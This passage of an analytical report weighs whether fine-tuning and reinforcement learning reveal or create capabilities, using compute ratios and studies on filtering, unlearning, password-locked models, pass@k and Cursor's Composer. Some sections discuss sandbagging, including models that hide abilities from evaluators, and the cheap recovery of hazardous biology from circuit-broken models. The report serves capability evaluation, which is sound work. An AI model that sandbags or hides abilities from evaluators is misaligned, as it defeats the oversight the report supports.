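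There is reason to think the filtered model would have caught up. O'Brien and colleagues also built a more lenient filter, which removed only documents that a classifier rated as more likely than not to be about the unwanted subjects. It removed 0.94% of the documents in the main training phase and 2.02% in the final one. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 5.7 billion tokens. So the unfiltered model seems to have learned the subjects from roughly as much relevant text as a 1% run could supply. This estimate is rough, because the classifier makes mistakes and other documents also help a model learn biology, but it suggests that a 1% budget is enough to teach this knowledge from nothing.

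Obtaining the text might be harder than paying for the compute. The run used 24,453 documents, and O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the source collections and tests. The compute for the attack would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much training in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands.

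The filtered models could still answer correctly when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They could read and apply the biology but had not stored it. Whether they "had the capability" therefore depends on whether the task allows a search tool, not on fine-tuning compute.

### Removing single words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge more precisely, using it as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Many documents mention medicine only in passing, so a filter that keeps or drops whole documents either loses a lot of useful text or lets some medical content through. Their classifier marked individual tokens instead. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaced them.

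They measured the loss in units of compute, as a kind of compute-equivalent gain in reverse. They trained a filtered model, noted its prediction error on medical text, and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to make errors of the same size. The slowdown is

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered, same error}}}.$$

In the largest model tested, which had 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens caused a slowdown by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering whole documents. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams.

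The slowdown is very large, but the 7,000 figure probably relies on extending the curve for unfiltered models below the range that the experiment covered. If each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the largest took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a seven-thousandth of that is 5.7 × 10¹⁶. The smallest model in the series, with 61 million parameters, took about eight times that amount.

Restoring the knowledge may not take much compute, even after a slowdown of 7,000. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had learned medicine normally and then gone through unlearning, a short training run that scrambles its representations of medical text. The table shows how much fine-tuning each of the largest models needed.

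| How the team suppressed medicine | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after normal pretraining | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 |
| Not training on medical tokens | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens | 13 |

If unlearning hides knowledge and filtering prevents it, teaching medical knowledge almost from nothing took only 13 times as much compute as restoring it when hidden. The difference almost disappears with a document filter, which lets some medicine through. A cut-off between revealed and created capabilities would have to fall inside this narrow range. Its position would also change with scale, because the fraction of pretraining compute needed for full recovery fell as the models grew, for both the filtered models and the unlearned one. The growing-denominator problem therefore arises even when the missing knowledge is known.

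The course of training distinguished hidden from absent capabilities more clearly than the total amount of training did. The unlearned model started with about three times the prediction error of the model with replaced tokens, so it initially appeared less capable, but its error dropped steeply within a couple of steps. The filtered models improved gradually, as expected if they were learning something new.

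### Knowledge stored where questions cannot reach it

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a case where the rule fails in the other direction. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), they trained small language models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of these people, then asked the same kinds of questions about the other half.

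Models pretrained on only one version of each biography could reproduce the text but answered almost none of the questions about the second group. Fine-tuning had taught them the question-and-answer format, and more fine-tuning of this kind did not help. Models pretrained on several wordings of each biography, with the sentences in different orders, answered most of the questions correctly.

The models' weights contained the facts about the second group, since a model could recite them when prompted with the start of the right biography. An evaluator who saw only the failed fine-tuning would wrongly conclude that the facts were absent. A higher cut-off would not have corrected this mistake, because the failure came from how the model had stored the facts.

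The models arguably lacked the relevant capability, answering questions, and had only memorised strings of words, which would make "absent" the right verdict. But a security evaluator would care that a suitable prompt could extract the information. The finding also fits Yang's run on little-known texts, which worked only with many restatements.

### How closely these models resemble natural ones

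A password lock is a simple switch, and the locked model was recently trained to give good answers, so the good behaviour may be unusually easy to bring out. In a model that wasn't deliberately locked, an ability might be spread across many situations or never have been used for the task in question. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging.

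Natural latent abilities could need more compute to elicit than the results from password-locked models suggest, which would bring them closer to abilities that have to be taught. One experiment tested part of this concern on small transformers that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Models locked from the beginning of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though still not much. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that abilities may also be harder to elicit from models that sandbag because of goals they have developed, or because they reason their way to it, than from password-locked ones.

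Filtering is artificial in a different way because it removes a whole subject and leaves neighbouring ones intact, whereas ordinary pretraining data usually includes at least a little of everything. It also targets facts, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can durably prevent precise knowledge but not tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on a small set of documents. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier identifies text related to medical knowledge, which may not be the text that most improves medical ability.

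Neither technique has yet produced a large model that was trained on text about a subject but lacks the ability to reason about it, which would be closer to the disputed cases in mathematics and programming. The models are also small by current standards, and Rathi and Radford say larger ones might learn a good deal from the few relevant passages that a filter misses.

### Scoring three cut-offs

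The table applies cut-offs of 0.01%, 1% and one third to these experiments and to two earlier cases, from Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study of medical codes and Yang's run on little-known texts, in which the model lacked specific facts. "Untested" means the experiment stopped before reaching the cut-off, and "missing" means there is no figure to compare with the cut-off.

| Study | True state | Ratio needed | At 0.01% | At 1% | At one third |
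|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues, good demonstrations of code or mathematics | Hidden | Below 0.0002% (estimate) | Revealed: right | Revealed: right | Revealed: right |
| Greenblatt and colleagues, reinforcement learning from random answers | Hidden | Not reached; run used under 0.01% (estimate) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability*, fine-tuning of password-locked Mistral | Hidden | Missing; partial recovery | Missing | Missing | Missing |
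| Jain and colleagues, skill learned and then covered over | Hidden | Missing; a few steps | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Jain and colleagues, control models | Absent | Missing; many more steps | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| O'Brien and colleagues, circuit-broken models | Hidden | About 0.006% or less | Revealed: right | Revealed: right | Revealed: right |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models | Largely absent | Above 0.055% | Absent: right | Untested; probably revealed: wrong | Untested; probably revealed: wrong |
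| Rathi and Radford, medical tokens replaced | Largely absent | Missing; 13 times the tokens needed after unlearning | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, one version of each biography | Stored but not extractable | Never reached | Absent: wrong | Absent: wrong | Absent: wrong |
| Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, codes with no sign of prior knowledge | Apparently absent | 0.0013% or less | Revealed: wrong | Revealed: wrong | Revealed: wrong |
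| Yang, little-known texts | Absent | 0.3% or less | Depends on the length of pretraining | Revealed: wrong | Revealed: wrong |

The ranges for hidden and absent capabilities overlap. Teaching the medical codes took a ratio of about 0.0013%, while recovering suppressed biology may have taken up to 0.006%. A cut-off low enough to classify the codes as created could therefore misclassify the biology as created. With a cut-off of 1% or one third, almost everything a model learns from a well-chosen text counts as revealed, so that classification carries very little information.

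Latent abilities that fine-tuning fails to bring out need a different method. Fine-tuning in the same way with more compute would probably have changed little for the models that produced random tokens or the ones that had memorised biographies. A good demonstration, a different prompt or a direct change to the model's internal activity sometimes brought out abilities that fine-tuning had not.

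## Reinforcement learning at larger ratios

Most of the runs discussed so far had compute ratios below 2%. Developers of reasoning models now put far more than that into reinforcement learning, and at least one company reports ratios above 100%. A large ratio removes one reason for thinking that an ability was latent, but it doesn't show that the run created the ability. That would follow only if every method of eliciting a latent ability took little compute, and reinforcement learning can take a great deal.

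### How reinforcement learning uses compute

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each of the model's attempts. In the standard version, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe, an attempt earns 1 if its final answer is right or its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. A common form compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

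$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and Aᵢ is the weight that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of cases.

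A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and only 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% of the time. R1-Zero, the early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, made about 5.3 million attempts in training, so its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. If we assume, for illustration, that the attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, the run took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. The s1 experiment used about 1/3,500 of that compute to train on 1,000 worked solutions containing 4.7 million tokens. If each token held one bit that the model could not have predicted, the solutions supplied nearly as much information as the upper limit for R1-Zero's rewards.

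A reinforcement learning run can therefore have a high ratio and still teach the model little, although five million bits is enough to teach a lot. Yue and colleagues point out that in games such as Go, programs trained with reinforcement learning have found new strategies and surpassed human players.

Rewards carry even less information per token when attempts are long. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer models on programming tasks where an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* calls the final reward a noisy signal for where an attempt went wrong. During training, the company therefore inserts short hints, such as a list of available tools, at points where the model could have done better. It then trains the model to behave the same way without the hint. If the hint only reminds the model of something, this part of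 the training is elicitation, however much compute it uses.

### The range of ratios

DeepSeek published enough figures to calculate a ratio for R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining the base model took 2.664 million chip-hours, and extending it to longer passages took another 119,000. DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000 for R1, which is 147,000 chip-hours at its assumed price of $2 each. That total, which includes R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of training samples, is 5.3% of the chip-hours used for the base model.

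Chip-hours probably overstate the ratio in FLOP. R1-Zero accounts for 101,000 of the hours, or 3.6%. But pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND estimate (37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens), so the 1.6 × 10²² FLOP estimated above would be about 0.5% of that. R1-Zero's chips would then have run at around 4% of their top speed, well below the utilisation rates considered earlier for the same run. Either the attempts were longer than 8,000 tokens, or the chips were idle much of the time.

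DeepSeek reported a budget for post-training (everything after pretraining) of more than 10% of the pretraining cost for its later V3.2 model. Other developers' figures are often harder to convert into a ratio. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about nine days of post-training for an open 32-billion-parameter model, including repeated runs to find good settings. Pretraining still accounted for most of the chip-hours.

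The highest ratios come from Cursor, which released Composer 2 in March 2026. It built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. In a post quoted by Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, Cursor employee Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. That implies a ratio of about 3 (0.75/0.25). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) paraphrases this as a quarter of the "pretraining", which would exclude reinforcement learning, but Robinson's own wording includes it.

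Cursor says on its product page that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. If the shares for both models are accurate, Composer 2.5 received nearly twice as much additional compute as Composer 2.

| Model | Training counted | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training | 0.2% | Chip-hours |
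| DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of samples | 5.3% | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training | Over 10% | Cost |
| Composer 2 | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | About 300% | Compute share |
| Composer 2.5 | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | About 570% | Compute share |

Cursor's figures don't separate reinforcement learning from continued pretraining (further training to predict text, here mostly code). Moonshot's public congratulations, reproduced by Willison (2026), mention "high-compute RL training", so the reinforcement learning share was probably substantial. The ratio also depends on which model counts as the original. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that splits the remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2 and the further training that turned it into K2.5. If Kimi K2 is the original, the ratio would be 92.5/7.5,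 or about 12.

### What Cursor's training changed

Both Composer models are far above the EU's one-third threshold, and their scores changed from those of their base model, as the next table shows. SWE-bench Multilingual mostly tests isolated bug fixes, while Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of tasks. CursorBench comes from real coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. A harness is the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. All scores are percentages.

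| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | – |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beats Kimi K2.5 by 8.6 points in Cursor's harness, but by only 0.7 points against the score reported by Kimi's developer. Much of the 8.6-point gap may come from Composer 2 learning to use Cursor's tools. On this benchmark, a run with a ratio of 3 seems to have added little beyond what the base model could do in a setting that suited it. Composer 2 still leads by about 11 points on Terminal-Bench against the developer's reported score. It leads by 25 points on CursorBench, but Kimi's only score there comes from Cursor's harness.

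On a later, harder version of CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 52.2% for Composer 2. Cursor tested its own models on its own tasks and designed the training to match real use of its editor, so the CursorBench results are probably the most favourable.

Some of the improvement may come from continued pretraining. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining, then a little supervised fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning run. The better a copy predicted Cursor's code before reinforcement learning, the more reward it earned after a fixed number of steps. This agrees with what Shen and colleagues found for mathematics.

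None of these scores shows whether Kimi K2.5 could occasionally solve the tasks that Composer solves reliably. To find out, we need to know how often each model succeeds over many attempts.

### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

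$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a model has a 1% chance (p) of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts (pass@128). Its average score would make it look almost incapable of solving the problem, even though 128 attempts will usually include a correct solution.

The mathematics experiments used published models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. The results for programming and images followed the same pattern.

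When Yue and colleagues ran the training themselves, the model's single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. On the AIME 2024 contest, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most likely solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce correct solutions it could already reach, but doesn't add new ways of reasoning.

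Distillation gave the opposite result. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's solutions scored well above its base model across the whole range of k. If that base model was pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens, distillation used 0.05% to 0.07% as much compute as pretraining, the same ratio as for R1's smallest student.

Yue and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs were probably about as small. Each step used 128 questions with eight attempts of at most 8,192 tokens. If a run lasted 500 steps (a round number for illustration), it used no more compute than ordinary training on 5.6 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the 18 trillion pretraining tokens. Both ratios were therefore probably below 0.1%, yet the range of solvable problems expanded with distillation and narrowed with reinforcement learning. The main difference was that the distilled model saw solutions written by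 a stronger model.

Runs this small can't show what happens when reinforcement learning uses 5% or 300% as much compute as pretraining. Yue and colleagues leave open whether scaling up reinforcement learning would eventually give a model abilities its base model lacks.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

With enough attempts, a model can get a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Luck doesn't explain most of these successes, but the sample is small. Programming problems are a safer check, because code is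 very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

As with the medical codes, repeated failure doesn't rule out a rare success. After 128 failures in a row, a model's success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Yue and colleagues note that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large. Whether a problem counts as within a model's reach therefore depends on the chosen k. They argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is realistic, which is reasonable for short mathematics problems.

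The choice of k matters much more for long tasks. Suppose a programming task takes 200 steps, all of which must be correct, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. Its chance of finishing is about 0.0035%, and its pass@128 is about 0.4%. If training raises the success rate per step to 99.5%, the model finishes 37% of the time and its pass@128 is almost 100%. By this measure, training created an ability almost from nothing, although it only made the model more reliable at steps it already nearly always got right.

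Cursor reports that Composer 2's average score and its best result out of several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning, on held-out tasks and on CursorBench. It takes this as a sign that training increased the range of correct solutions the model can reach, in contrast to the pattern Yue and colleagues found. That may be right, but a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one task, so better reliability per step could also produce both increases. The comparison also starts after continued pretraining, so it doesn't show what Kimi K2.5 could do with the same number of attempts.

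A fall in pass@k also does not prove that training removed an ability, because the model may still hold solutions that it no longer produces. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied. When Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of the trained model's answers to match the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Lost variety therefore explains only part of the fall. Some of the rest could come from the kind of "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues found, which hides an ability without removing it.

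### Longer training and harder tasks

Some researchers answered that the runs in such studies were too short or the tasks too familiar. In the best-known reply, ProRL (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues claim in the title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundaries. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) write in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that Liu and colleagues reported gains on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models did badly.

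*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a more cautious study that shares four authors with ProRL, tracked the verified solutions a model keeps, gains and loses during reinforcement learning. It found that current methods can make existing successes more reliable while the model loses access to other correct solutions. In some trained models, the choice of each word became less certain, which can look like more exploration, even as the final answers became more uniform.

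The choice of training problems also matters. *Composition-RL* (2026) combined existing mathematics problems into harder ones. After ordinary training on about 12,000 problems, further training on problems built from two originals raised the score on AIME 2024 by 9.7 points and on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro by 5.2. Adding a stage with problems built from three originals raised scores by another 2 points on average. The new problems used only mathematics already in the old ones, so the benefit came from having to combine it. But these are average scores, which could rise without any change in pass@k at high k.

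*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) does report pass@k, and both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The method uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of what a model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on problems near or beyond that edge, and reinforcement learning consolidates what the model has learned. Because the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, the result resembles the one for distillation and doesn't show that reinforcement learning can produce such patterns by itself.

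### Holding the ratio fixed

All these experiments start from models whose pretraining text is largely unknown, so nobody can be sure what the models had already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this uncertainty by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems, for example about animals in a zoo. Each problem has a known number of arithmetic operations, which sets its difficulty. In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

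They then ran reinforcement learning on problems of four levels of difficulty, with 204,800 samples in every case. They give a formula for converting this into an equivalent number of pretraining tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}} = \frac{5}{3} \times N \times r \times L = \frac{5}{3} \times 204{,}800 \times 6 \times 2{,}048 \approx 4.2 \text{ billion}.$$

N is the number of samples, r the number of attempts at each and L the maximum length in tokens. The factor of 5/3 arises because reinforcement learning takes 10 operations per parameter for each token, while ordinary training takes 6. All four runs therefore had a ratio of about 42%, or somewhat less if the attempts were shorter than the maximum.

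The results still differed sharply depending on the difficulty of the training and test problems. On test problems within the pretraining range, training improved the score with one attempt but never pass@128, whichever training set the team used. This matches what Yue and colleagues found. On harder test problems, pass@128 rose consistently, by up to 42 points, when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. Those problems were just beyond the pretraining range, and the base model sometimes solved them. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were not in that training set and which the base model could hardly ever solve. When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, the model rarely earned a reward and learned little.

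Another set of experiments varied pretraining and kept reinforcement learning the same. In pretraining, the models learned to solve problems of all lengths in one setting, such as a zoo. The pretraining problems in a second setting, such as schools, were only the simplest ones, with two operations. Half the reinforcement learning problems came from each setting. When the simple school problems made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the models failed to transfer their skill to schools. At 1%, they learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations. In a related experiment, 0.1% was enough if the examples covered the full range of difficulty. A small change in the pretraining data therefore determined whether reinforcement learning at the same ratio worked.

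Reinforcement learning helped most when a model had partly learned the skill in pretraining. When problems with 8 to 10 operations made up about 20% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning added more than 22 points to pass@128 on the hardest problems. Models with more thorough coverage started from a higher score and gained less. Cursor similarly selected and created harder problems when Composer began to solve most of its training problems.

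Zhang, Neubig and Yue also compared ways of using a fixed amount of further compute. Models scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems when part of it went to supervised training on problems just beyond the pretraining range and the rest to reinforcement learning, compared with reinforcement learning alone. Since total compute was the same, the difference came from the kind of training.

As in the long-division case, these models already had the parts from pretraining, but the ability to combine them was new. For the hardest problems, many correct solutions had structures unlike those the model had seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also cite an experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models learned through reinforcement learning to combine functions in ways that the base model could not. A supporter of elicitation could reply that reinforcement learning created nothing, because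 pretraining had taught the models every operation and they only learned to apply more of them in a row. Zhang, Neubig and Yue partly agree, since they hold that reinforcement learning needs "seeds" in the base model and can't produce an ability from nothing.

In these studies, the outcome depended on what pretraining covered and how hard the training tasks were, and the compute ratio predicted very little. At the same ratio of about 42%, reinforcement learning could sharpen an existing skill, extend it or achieve almost nothing. The evidence for extension is strongest in very small models on artificial arithmetic, and it may not carry over to large models. A more direct test for Composer would be to give Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2.5 the same programming tasks, with several hundred attempts per task and a harness that suits each model. The test would count the steps each model gets right as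 well as the tasks it completes.
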